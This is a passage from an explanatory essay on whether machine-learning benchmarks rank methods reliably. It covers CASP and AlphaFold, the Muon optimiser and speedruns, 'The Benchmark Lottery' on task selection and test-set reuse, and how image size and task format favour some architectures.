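so models that are really 90 and 95 percent accurate score 82 and 86 percent. The gap shrinks but the order survives. Hardt's group proved that, with unreliable labellers, it is best to collect a single label for each example and spend the rest of the budget on more examples. This relies on the mistakes being haphazard. If labellers consistently confuse two breeds of dog, a model that learns their confusion can overtake one that tells the breeds apart.

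None of this guarantees that benchmarks pick good methods. Hardt writes that the field got away with neglecting the theory "mostly by sheer luck", and treats the success of benchmarks as visible only in hindsight. The essay's main argument for that success is that machine learning advanced mostly through competition on leaderboards, so anyone who believes in the progress must grant that benchmarks in some sense worked. This argument is weaker than the evidence about rankings, because chips became much faster and datasets much larger in the same years, and a field with worse tests might also have advanced.

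### Protein structure prediction

A contest win is more telling when the method then proves useful to people with no interest in the contest. Freiesleben and Zezulka give protein structure prediction as the clearest case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, researchers who try to compute it from the amino acid sequence have competed in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction.

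CASP runs every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have just worked out or soon will, but have not yet published. Teams receive only the sequences and send in predicted shapes, which independent assessors compare with the experimental results. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the chain is close to its true position. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with nearly 3 for the next best team.

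John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. By then, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2. Most of them wanted the shape of a protein they were studying, so the method that won the contest was also useful for research outside it.

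CASP also shows that a benchmark can favor a different architecture over an established one. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018 with a deep convolutional network. For 2020 the team replaced it with a design based on attention, the mechanism transformers use to compare every piece of the input with every other, and the results improved greatly.

Unlike CIFAR-10, CASP keeps its test set secret, because each round uses new proteins whose shapes nobody can look up. Its success supports Wayne's method, but it does not help to explain why public test sets have remained reliable after years of reuse. The contest was also not sufficient by itself, since AlphaFold 2 learned from well over a hundred thousand structures that experimenters had placed in a public archive over half a century.

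### Muon

Muon comes from contests with a public test that anyone may try as often as they like. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) gave cheaper experiments as the reason for pursuing speed. Short runs let researchers repeat a comparison many times and detect small differences that chance would otherwise hide. The paper's record was 1.9 times as fast as the previous one, and Muon later broke it.

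Researchers call a weight-adjusting rule such as Muon an optimiser. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts the step for each weight separately, according to how large that weight's recent corrections have been. Muon treats all the weights between two layers as one matrix. It averages the recent corrections into a matrix M, which one can write as

M = U S Vᵀ

where U and V contain a set of independent directions and S contains the strength of the correction in each. In practice a few directions are far stronger than the rest. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal, so that M becomes approximately U Vᵀ and the weaker directions also affect the weights. Jordan and colleagues suspect that these rare directions matter for learning.

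Calculating U, S and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix down and then applies a short formula five times, which changes each strength x into

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

If M has two directions and one is ten times as strong as the other, their strengths are 0.995 and 0.0995 after the scaling, and 0.70 and 0.71 after the five rounds. The procedure adds less than 1 percent to the computation for typical language models.

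David Carlson and colleagues had already equalised corrections in this way in 2015, and Mark Tuddenham and colleagues proposed a close relative of Muon in 2022. In the best experiment by Tuddenham's group, a well-tuned standard optimiser beat the new one, and few people took notice. Muon averages the corrections before equalising them instead of afterwards. It also replaces an exact calculation with a fast approximation, which matters a great deal when the score is measured in seconds.

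The other contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people race to train a language model of 124 million weights to a fixed accuracy in predicting web text. It started from a program that took 45 minutes on eight GPUs. In October 2024, Muon made training 35 percent faster, which set a record. By January 2025 the time was down to 3 minutes, and later that year to 2 minutes and 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Muon was one of more than a dozen changes that produced the overall speedup.

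Jordan argues that such contests are better evidence than papers, and a post by varunneal on later refinements of Muon quotes him as saying "I only trust speedruns." Many papers have announced optimisers that beat AdamW, but hardly anyone uses them, usually because the authors tuned their own method carefully and AdamW carelessly. In a speedrun, a new method has to beat the previous record, which other people have already tuned. Muon takes slightly longer per step than AdamW, so if AdamW could make as much progress per step with better settings, anyone could set a record by switching back to it. Seven different people set the next twelve records, and none of them switched back.

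When Jordan and colleagues described Muon in late 2024, they did not know whether it would work for models above 20 billion weights. Moonshot AI's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) found that it did after two changes, which were to pull the weights steadily towards zero and to correct the size of the steps in each matrix. Muon then needed about half as much computation as AdamW for the same result. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues used it to train a model with 400 billion weights (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026), and PyTorch lists GLM-5, which has 744 billion, among the models trained with Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, about 13,000 times the size of the one in the speedrun. Its makers adopted Muon because training converged faster and was more stable. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Muon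 had become the usual choice for large open models of this type whose makers disclose how they train them.

Researchers still dispute how much faster Muon is. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* tuned each optimiser separately and found that the speedup of Muon and similar methods over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 100 million weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. That is far below Moonshot's estimate, and if the trend continued the advantage would soon disappear. But companies that spend heavily on training have kept choosing Muon for much larger models, which would be odd if it were no better. They may also choose it to save memory, since Muon stores one running average per weight and AdamW stores two. As with accuracy on ImageNet, the speedrun seems to have ranked the methods correctly without giving a reliable measure of the gap between them.

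A contest can also pick a winner without showing why it wins. *Muon is Not That Special* (Gelberg, 2026) reports that optimisers work just as well as Muon when they give the directions random strengths or reverse their order of strength. If so, making the strengths equal isn't the essential part of Muon, although the speedrun still correctly ranked Muon above AdamW. Muon's success shows that a result on 32-pixel pictures can carry over to enormous text models, but because Muon is an optimiser, not an architecture, it cannot show that CIFAR-10 ranks architectures fairly.

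### Concessions and possible refutations

Hardt accepts nearly all the criticisms of benchmarks. Competition encourages people to game the score, and a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target (Goodhart's law). Benchmarks narrow what researchers work on, and models learn quirks of the data. Datasets also carry social prejudices, and building them has depended on badly paid labellers. After listing such complaints, Hardt writes, "All of this is true." Hardt also questions whether rankings remain trustworthy for language models.

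Another complaint, which Hardt finds especially persuasive, is that benchmarks serve the aims of industry and give large technology companies an advantage. AlphaFold 2 fits this description, since it came from a company owned by Google's parent. Muon fits it less well, since a handful of individuals developed it in contests where one attempt takes seconds or minutes. The cost of entering a benchmark therefore seems to make a large difference to who can win.

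These concessions don't refute the central claim, because a narrow and unfair benchmark can still rank methods correctly. Retraining the same architectures on many other datasets could refute it, if their ranking often reversed by margins too large to be chance. A few swaps between architectures that perform almost equally would not be enough.

The stronger claim, that benchmarks pick the best available method, would also be false if an abandoned design, retrained with modern methods, beat its rivals on problems people care about.

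## The case that benchmark choice is a lottery

Many benchmarks are suites, and the winner of a suite can depend on a single task. Take three models with these invented scores:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average of all four | Average without task 1 | Average without task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 81 | 79 | 60 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 83.3 |
| B | 80 | 78 | 80 | 76 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
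| C | 68 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 76.3 |

Model B has the best average, although it is not the best model on any task. If the benchmark's makers had left out task 4, A would have won by four points, and without task 1, C would have won by three. The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. Averaging the models' ranks on the four tasks instead of their scores puts C first and B last.

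Dehghani and colleagues argue that much the same happens with real benchmarks, and that researchers then mistake the winner for the better method. Like Hardt, they credit shared benchmarks with much of the field's progress, but they think a method can succeed only if it suits the tests its field has accepted and arrives at the right moment. Their 2021 paper describes four sources of luck: the choice of tasks, pressure from other researchers to use certain benchmarks, the tricks and reused test data that build up around a benchmark, and the freedom of authors in some fields to choose their own tests.

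### Ranking the same models on fewer tasks

"The Benchmark Lottery" uses the term "task selection bias" to describe how the winner depends on the choice of tasks. To measure this bias, it re-ranks existing models on parts of several benchmark suites.

One of these was SuperGLUE, which has eight tests of English language understanding, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues chose the tests from about 30 proposals, dropping those that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT, a leading transformer language model of the time (*SuperGLUE*, 2019). They weighted all eight equally because they had no fair way to choose other weights.

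Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of 55 transformer models on each of the eight SuperGLUE tasks and averaged them over every possible set of tasks. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) had supplied the models by rebuilding dozens of published transformer variants in one codebase and pretraining them all on the same web text. Six different models came first in at least one of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Those 70 sets produced almost 60 different rankings of the top three models, and almost 60 of the top five.

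"The Benchmark Lottery" also examines the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which tests how well a pretrained image model adapts to new tasks from a few examples. Its 19 tasks fall into three groups, which cover ordinary photographs, specialist images such as satellite pictures and tissue samples, and scenes in which the model must count objects or judge distances. Among 32 models, a different one came first in each group, and 12 came first on at least one task. On some tasks, the ranking of models correlated negatively with the overall ranking.

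The last suite, RL Unplugged, is for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from a log of earlier behaviour and cannot try out actions during training. The comparison covered seven methods on 46 Atari video games and nine tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies.

For each suite, they calculated Kendall's tau between the ranking on each single task and the overall ranking, then averaged the results. If there are no ties, two rankings with a correlation of τ agree on a share (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of models, which gives the last column here:

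| Suite | Models | Tasks | Average τ, single task and overall ranking | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 55 | 8 | 0.65 | 82% |
| VTAB | 32 | 19 | 0.60 | 80% |
| RL Unplugged, Atari | 7 | 46 | 0.49 | 75% |
| RL Unplugged, control | 7 | 9 | 0.54 | 77% |

A single task puts roughly a fifth to a quarter of the pairs in the opposite order from the overall ranking. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so a single task is still a useful guide. A task probably agrees a little less with the rest of its suite than with the overall ranking, because the overall ranking includes the task's own results.

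Ranking models by their average score also assumes that people need all-round models. One bad result can greatly lower the rank of a model that is excellent on the other tasks, yet a hospital that wants to sort tissue samples doesn't need a model that can also judge the distance to the next car. Some averages count the same thing twice, as VTAB does with two tasks that use the same computer-generated pictures. On Atari, the mean depends mostly on a few games in which programs score far higher than people. Many researchers therefore report the median, which ranks the methods differently.

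More recent studies of this kind have mostly found milder effects. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) compares ten models on 22 tasks of classifying brain activity from infrared light measurements. Rankings based on only five tasks had a median Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking, but the correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 depending on the tasks chosen. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well language models judge the urgency of medical cases. Leaving out one of its five data sources moved GPT-5-mini from third place to eighth, while the best and worst models kept their places. In *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models of data from wearable devices, the same three models ranked highest after several changes to the scoring.

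### Pressure to use the same benchmarks

A selection of tasks matters more when many papers share it. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this happens because reviewers and readers expect results on a few familiar benchmarks. They checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Raji and colleagues describe GLUE and SuperGLUE as the field's general marker of progress in language processing. This reliance matters more if GLUE favours some architectures over others, and Dehghani and colleagues suspect that the format of its tasks favours transformers.

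The check on highly cited papers is suggestive, but it covers only successful papers, so it cannot show whether papers without GLUE results were rejected, went unread or were rare.

A benchmark can also become standard for reasons that have little to do with its quality. A test of whether models make verbs agree with their subjects became more popular after researchers used it to show that older recurrent networks had an advantage over transformers. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs used to test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from the other. Almost every paper on that problem had to report SNLI results, but researchers later found that a program could often get the right answer from one of the two sentences alone. By then, reviewers were used to asking for SNLI results. "The Benchmark Lottery" observes that such habits make a broken benchmark difficult to fix.

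### Tricks and repeated use of the test set

Dehghani and colleagues call benchmarks "stateful" because new methods are compared with earlier ones whose developers have already learned how to score well. On GLUE, researchers found that models did better on some small tasks if they were first trained on MNLI, a much larger one. This became common practice, along with other steps known in papers as "standard GLUE tricks". A new architecture that cannot use these tricks is at a disadvantage, even if it would score highest when no model used them. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, the order of NASNet and Shake-Shake depended on whether both used cutout.

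Late entrants also know how earlier models did on the test set. The previous section described how someone could submit random answer sheets to a yes-or-no test, reverse the ones that scored below half, and take a majority vote. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analysed a close relative of this attack. With k sheets and n questions, a random sheet's score typically misses one half by an amount proportional to 1/√n. After the reversals, every sheet is therefore right slightly more often than not, by about 0.4/√n on average. The vote adds up k of these small advantages, while the chance fluctuations in the vote grow only as √k. As long as k is much smaller than n, the final score is roughly

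1/2 + 0.32 × √(k/n)

A thousand sheets and 10,000 questions give the 60 percent in the earlier example, which is ten points above the true accuracy. The margin of error grows only as √(log k) if researchers fix the models in advance, so the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the guarantee as exponentially worse when they use earlier scores to choose the next model. Once people have evaluated many more models than there are test examples, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good. CIFAR-10 has probably passed that point, since more papers have used it than it has test images.

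A deliberate attack could achieve this, but ordinary researchers do not seem to come close. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and found little sign that the leaderboard was misleading. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a similar finding from a study of about a hundred Kaggle contests. Dehghani and colleagues accept these results, along with the evidence from the new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

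Blum and Hardt have an explanation for this. They designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reveals a new score only if it is clearly better than the previous best, and otherwise repeats the old one. They proved that its error grows at most as the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples, whatever strategy competitors use. Researchers who only want to know whether a new model clearly beats their best one behave much as if they were using the Ladder, so they learn little about the test labels. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that attacking a test set through repeated submissions is harder when each question has many possible answers, as with ImageNet's thousand classes.

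People can still gain a little by testing more often than their rivals, which Dehghani and colleagues compare to buying more lottery tickets. The ImageNet organisers allowed each team two submissions a week to their test server. According to an announcement by ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. The rule allowed fewer than 50 over that period, and the team made more than 40 within five days. The organisers said the team's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked Baidu not to submit for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake.

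The advantage was probably small. With 100,000 test images and an error of 5 percent, chance typically shifts the measured error by about 0.07 percentage points. The luckiest of 200 equally good, unrelated systems would look about 0.2 points better than it was. Versions of one system share most of their mistakes, so picking the best of them would gain less. A gain that small could change the order of two nearly tied teams, but it is tiny compared with AlexNet's lead over the runner-up in 2012.

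### Fields in which authors choose their own tests

In some fields, researchers have never agreed on a benchmark, or they use the same one in different ways. Authors can then choose a test that suits their method, which Dehghani and colleagues call rigging the lottery. They think this often happens without authors intending to deceive. An author who fears a negative review may leave out the experiments that went badly.

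"The Benchmark Lottery" gives recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on what people have watched or bought, as one example. Popular datasets such as MovieLens generally have no official test set or metric. Some researchers test on a random part of the data and others on the most recent part. They also use different metrics, and the paper cites methods whose ranking reverses when the metric changes.

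Changing the metric can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose each user wants one particular film. System X always puts that film tenth on its list, while system Y puts it first for half the users and leaves it out for the rest. If the metric is how often the film appears among the first ten suggestions, X scores 100 percent and Y scores 50. Another common metric, NDCG, gives less credit for films further down the list. A film in first place earns 1 and one in tenth place earns 0.29, so Y wins with 0.5 to X's 0.29.

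The Arcade Learning Environment is a standard collection of Atari games, but researchers disagree about how to use it. They differ on whether to end a training game when the player loses a life or when the game is over, whether to use 49 games or 57, and whether to tune their settings once for all the games or separately for each. The games contain no randomness, so a program can do well by memorising a series of moves. Researchers add randomness to prevent this, but they do it in different ways.

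Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can change which forecasting method looks best. They ran 13 methods on 13 datasets and looked for the selection of datasets on which each method ranked highest. With four datasets, about as many as most papers use, they could present six of the methods as the best and ten as among the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40 percent.

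Researchers who can choose their datasets can make even a pointless method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a method that throws away the first quarter of every data series before comparing it with others. It beat the ordinary comparison on all 20 hand-picked datasets, but results on the whole archive confirmed that discarding the data was a bad idea.

These experiments show that authors could choose tasks that favor their method, but they don't measure how often authors do so. They also support using common benchmarks, because a fixed set of tasks removes that choice. Dehghani and colleagues agree that the lack of a shared test slows a field and can create an illusion of progress.

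### How much of the disagreement is noise

A change of winner means little if the best models are about equally good. Among the variants that Narang and colleagues trained, the ten best SuperGLUE averages lie between 75.2 and 76.8. They had copied their training method from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which reports a standard deviation of 0.416 points in the SuperGLUE average when one model was trained ten times from different random starting weights. Ten runs of a single model would then typically spread over about 1.3 points, nearly as much as the 1.5 points that separate these ten different models.

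Leaving out tasks makes the average score noisier, because some tasks are tiny and each remaining task counts for more. The scores come from SuperGLUE's validation sets, which have only 57 examples for CommitmentBank, a task about whether one statement follows from another, and 104 for a task about what a pronoun refers to. Over the ten runs, the CommitmentBank score had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. In an average of four tasks, that variation alone would typically move a model's score by 0.8 points, more than twice the gap between the two best models on the full suite.

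A smaller comparison in the 2021 paper fits this explanation. Dehghani and colleagues compare a handful of very different variants on 11 selections of SuperGLUE tasks. Two close relatives, the Switch Transformer and the mixture-of-experts transformer, together win eight. Both send each token through only a small part of a large network. Adaptive softmax wins two selections, both of which include CommitmentBank. The Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, wins only the selection that contains just the pronoun task.

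Much of the reshuffling at the top of SuperGLUE could therefore be noise. The ranking in "The Benchmark Lottery" can't show how much, because it uses one score per model and task. The paper itself recommends repeated runs for this reason.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for VTAB, where the groups of tasks call for different abilities and each group has its own winner. But the VTAB models differ in size and pretraining data as well as architecture. The same ResNet pretrained on two different collections of photographs counts as two models, so the winner can change while the architecture stays the same.

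Tests can also agree on which models are strong and still order them differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) finds that a single factor explains 95 percent of the variation in language models' scores across a set of cybersecurity tasks. But two tests of how well models rate the severity of software flaws agreed only weakly on the order of the same ten models (Kendall's tau of 0.29), and some models moved by up to five places. The two tests used incompatible rules for extracting and scoring the models' answers, so some of the disagreement may have come from the scoring programs.

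### Whether a different winner would have changed research

Dehghani and colleagues also make the larger claim that the choice of benchmarks leads researchers to neglect whole classes of models. A new winner supports this only if it belongs to a different class from the old one. On SuperGLUE, nearly all the candidates were transformers. Two variants that replaced attention with convolutions scored 63.1 and 58.3, compared with 71.7 for the ordinary transformer, and neither reached the top five in any of the 11 selections. Dehghani and colleagues concede that benchmark suites are good at filtering out architectures that do badly on most tasks.

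This doesn't prove that convolutions are worse for language. Narang and colleagues used almost the same hyperparameters for every variant, and those settings may have suited the standard transformer best. They tried tuning the Universal Transformer, but only two of 25 configurations improved on their first attempt and none matched the standard model. They didn't run a similar search for the convolutional variants. SuperGLUE's makers had also chosen tasks partly by testing BERT, so they never considered which tasks would have been too easy for a convolutional network.

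Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, separated noise from real differences more carefully. They tested 20 newer changes to the transformer in models with 1.2 billion weights and compared their average accuracy on 12 language tasks. To measure the noise, they trained the unmodified model three times. Eight of the changes had effects indistinguishable from noise, and only two were clear improvements after correction for the number of comparisons.

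They then trained some of the modified models again with 3 billion weights. The changes that had seemed to help now ranked quite differently, with a Spearman correlation of −0.27 between the two rankings. One of the two clear improvements made training break down. But in all nine modified models that finished training, the change helped or hurt as it had before. The exact order of small improvements is thus close to random, though large failures are much easier to reproduce.

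The choice of metric can matter more than the choice of tasks. One modified model replaced the softmax, the step that makes attention weights add up to one, with a function that treats each weight separately. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, was only 2.4 percent higher than the unmodified model's, but its accuracy on the 12 tasks was 16 points lower. A researcher who looked only at the loss might have considered the design promising.

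None of these comparisons shows what researchers would have done if a different model had won, and the rankings don't include designs that researchers gave up on early.

### Remedies and their adoption by 2026

Dehghani and colleagues advise benchmark makers to define the problem clearly, provide several fixed splits of the data into training and test sets, and specify how many times to repeat each run and which statistical test to use. They advise users to limit how much they tune their models and to report size, speed and energy use as well as accuracy.

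"The Benchmark Lottery" includes a checklist for reviewers. It covers whether a reviewer who demands another dataset has any reason beyond its being a "must-have", and whether the submitting authors have the resources for the extra experiments. The paper suggests treating a benchmark score as a sanity check, so that a new approach has time to mature before it must beat the best existing method. It also recommends "living" benchmarks, whose makers keep adding examples, correcting labels and retiring old data.

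Living benchmarks have caught on, at least for language models. *LiveBench* (2024) introduced a suite with regularly updated questions, to reduce the chance that models have seen the answers in training. LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, had reached its sixth version by early 2026. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) counts 56 uses of that version, almost as many as the 57 for SWE-Bench, a popular programming benchmark.

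Some benchmark makers now also check how far their rankings depend on the choice of tasks or scoring, as in *fNIRSAtlas*, *AcuityBench* and *OpenMHC*. Repeated runs are spreading more slowly, partly because training takes so long. Zhao and colleagues needed about three days on two machines to train each model with 3 billion weights, and even at the smaller size they repeated the training for only three of their designs. In 2026, five years after the benchmark lottery paper, they still had to recommend repeated runs as a new standard. Such tests can also leave a ranking largely undecided. On five tasks that *fNIRSAtlas* shares with an earlier suite, only three of the 45 pairs of models differed significantly.

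Reviewers seem to have changed least. Some conferences had asked them by 2020 not to insist on state-of-the-art results, but in 2026 Oh still described it as routine for reviewers to ask for a comparison with the current best method.

Researchers have also looked for small sets of tasks that can replace a large suite. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, found five time-series datasets that reproduced the ranking on all 112 with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, although their methods did little better than random choice for recommender systems. For AI agents, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that randomly chosen tasks gave correlations as low as 0.54, while tasks of medium difficulty gave 0.94 on average and never less than 0.87. A good selection can save a lot of computation and avoid the most misleading rankings that a small random sample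 can produce. But because the tasks are selected to reproduce the ranking on the full suite, any bias in the original choice of tasks remains.

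## The case that input format and data favour some architectures

Re-ranking models on parts of SuperGLUE mostly changed the order of transformers relative to one another. To see whether a benchmark can favour a whole class of architectures, one has to look at the size of each input, the layout of the data and the number of training examples.

### What a larger image costs

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. An ImageNet image cropped to 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, which is 49 times as many. This difference matters more for some architectures than for others.

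In a dense layer, every unit has a separate weight for every input value. For d inputs and h units, Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026), in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, give the number of weights as

(d + 1) × h

where the 1 stands for a constant that each unit adds. A first layer of 1,000 units therefore needs about 3.1 million weights for a CIFAR-10 picture and 150.5 million for an ImageNet photograph. The second number is six times the size of the whole of ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers and 25 million weights.

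For a convolutional layer with F filters, each covering r by r pixels in C colours, the number of weights is

(r² × C + 1) × F

Image size does not appear in this formula, because the layer uses the same filters everywhere. On a larger image, it applies them in more places.

Attention becomes expensive much faster, because it compares every token with every other. If each pixel is a token, 49 times as many pixels make 49² = 2,401 times as many pairs:

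| | 32 × 32 image | 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Weights in a dense layer of 1,000 units | 3.1 million | 150.5 million |
| Weights in a convolutional layer of 64 filters, 3 × 3 | 1,792 | 1,792 |
| Multiplications in that convolutional layer | 1.8 million | 86.7 million |
| Pairs of pixels | 1.0 million | 2.5 billion |
| Pairs of 16 × 16 patches | 16 | 38,416 |

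The last row shows how the Vision Transformer avoids the problem. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced this architecture after concluding that attention between all pixels "does not scale to realistic input sizes". They cut the image into square patches and treated each patch as one token. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches P pixels wide, gives

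N = HW / P²

tokens. At 224 by 224 pixels, with patches of 16 by 16, that is 196 tokens and about 38,000 pairs.

With so few tokens, the comparisons are a small part of the work. A transformer layer also processes each token by itself, which takes about 12nd² multiplications in the usual design for n tokens of d numbers each. Comparing and mixing the tokens takes about 2n²d multiplications, or n/(6d) times as many. In the Base size of the Vision Transformer, d is 768, so the comparisons add only 4 percent to the work for 196 patches. They would add 22 percent if the tokens were all the pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture. For all the pixels of an ImageNet photograph, they would take eleven times as much work as everything else in the layer.

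Measured speeds are consistent with this. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, timed a transformer of this size on images of different widths. Increasing the width from 160 to 384 pixels gave 5.8 times as many patches and 33 times as many pairs of patches, but the number of images processed per second fell only by a factor of seven, from 609 to 86.

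A design can therefore be practical on a benchmark of small images but need too much computation on larger ones. Shortly before the Vision Transformer, Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and colleagues built a very similar model with patches of 2 by 2 pixels. This gives 256 tokens for a 32-by-32-pixel image, but 12,544 tokens and 157 million pairs of tokens for a 224-by-224-pixel one. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the earlier model worked only for small images.

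The benchmark does not completely fix the input format, however. ImageNet's photographs were the same in 2020 as in 2012, but researchers had begun to split them into patches, which made other new designs practical too. *Pay Attention to MLPs* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of these, gMLP, which was built without attention. Each gMLP layer has one learned weight for every pair of positions, so it needs 38,416 weights for 196 patches but would need 2.5 billion for single pixels.

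All these computing requirements follow from arithmetic. The claim that they kept researchers away from certain designs is an inference, but a fairly safe one here, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe several earlier attempts to reduce computation by limiting which pixels a model compares.

### Two versions of ResNet

An architecture can also change shape to fit its input. ResNet is a good example because its inventors built one version for each dataset and described both in the same paper, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Both versions repeat a block of two or three convolutional layers with a shortcut around it. If the layers turn the input x into F(x), the block passes on

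y = F(x) + x

A block with nothing useful to add can learn to make F(x) zero, so extra blocks should do little harm. The rest of the network differs a lot between the two versions:

| | CIFAR-10 version | ImageNet version |
|---|---|---|
| Input width (pixels) | 32 | 224 |
| First layer | 16 filters, 3 × 3 | 64 filters, 7 × 7, halving the width |
| Pooling before the main layers | none | halves the width again |
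| Width of the image inside each stage | 32, 16, 8 | 56, 28, 14, 7 |
| Filters per 3 × 3 layer in each stage | 16, 32, 64 | 64, 128, 256, 512 |
| Depths tested (layers) | 20 to 1,202 | 18 to 152 |
| Weights (millions) | 0.27 to 19.4 | 12 to 60 |

The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 versions have to differ because their pictures are different sizes. The ImageNet version halves the width five times and the CIFAR-10 version only twice, so both end with a grid of seven or eight positions on each side. With CIFAR-10 pictures, the last stage of the ImageNet version would have only one position, and eight of the nine weights in a 3 by 3 filter would multiply only the zeros that pad the edge. If the ImageNet version used the CIFAR-10 opening, its first stage would have to cover 16 times as many positions.

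The differences in depth and width were more a matter of choice. Kaiming He and colleagues wanted to study very deep networks on CIFAR-10, so they kept the design simple and used few filters. Each main layer takes about 2.4 million multiplications per picture. Even 1,202 layers take only about 2.8 billion, a quarter of what the 152-layer network needs for one ImageNet photograph. Training on CIFAR-10 also processed only about 8 million pictures, counting repeats, compared with up to 154 million for ImageNet. The small pictures made it practical to try a network of more than a thousand layers.

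Kaiming He and colleagues found that the deepest network they tested did best on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, error fell from 22.9 percent with 50 layers to 21.4 percent with 152. On CIFAR-10, the best run with 110 layers had an error of 6.4 percent, while the network with 1,202 layers had an error of 7.9 percent, although it made almost no mistakes on the training pictures. They blame overfitting, since the larger network has 19.4 million weights for 50,000 training pictures. ResNet-50 has even more weights and does well on ImageNet, which has far more training pictures.

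On both datasets, deeper networks did worse than shallower ones without shortcuts. On ImageNet, the error was 28.5 percent with 34 layers and 27.9 percent with 18. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error was almost three points lower than the 18-layer network's. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network without shortcuts misclassified more than 60 percent of the pictures. A researcher with only one of the two benchmarks would still have found the shortcut, but the shape of the network would have depended on which benchmark they had.

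### Tasks that compare two texts

In language processing, the argument about format is about how many texts each question contains. Dehghani and colleagues point out that most of the tasks in GLUE require a model to compare two texts. In MultiNLI (MNLI), for example, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A transformer normally reads the two sentences as one sequence, so attention can match each word of the first with any word of the second. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring words, and its filters stay the same whatever the words are. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally practical tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop convolutional language models.

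"The Benchmark Lottery" counts seven of GLUE's eight tasks as matching tasks. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), who made GLUE, list nine tasks, seven with pairs of texts and two with single sentences. They converted two of the pair tasks from other formats. In one, a program originally had to decide what a pronoun refers to. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and asked whether the new sentence followed from the original. In the other, a program had to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. They turned this into pairs of a question and a sentence that might contain the answer.

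This emphasis was intentional. An earlier collection, SentEval, tested programs that turn each sentence into a list of numbers without seeing any other sentence. Wang and colleagues wrote that the best systems for translation, question answering and inference relied on comparing texts directly, and they designed GLUE to encourage such methods. They also left out some single-sentence tasks because they considered them nearly solved, including TREC, in which a program sorts questions by type.

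Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, put the argument to the test. Three of the authors also wrote *The Benchmark Lottery*. They pretrained a transformer and three kinds of convolutional network on the same web text, each with about 230 million weights. On tasks with a single text, the best convolutional network usually came out slightly ahead:

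| Task | Transformer (%) | Best convolutional network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, Civil Comments | 81.2 | 81.8 |
| Toxic comments, Wikipedia | 91.5 | 93.8 |
| Film reviews, IMDb | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| Sentences from film reviews, SST-2 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
| Tweets, Sentiment140 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
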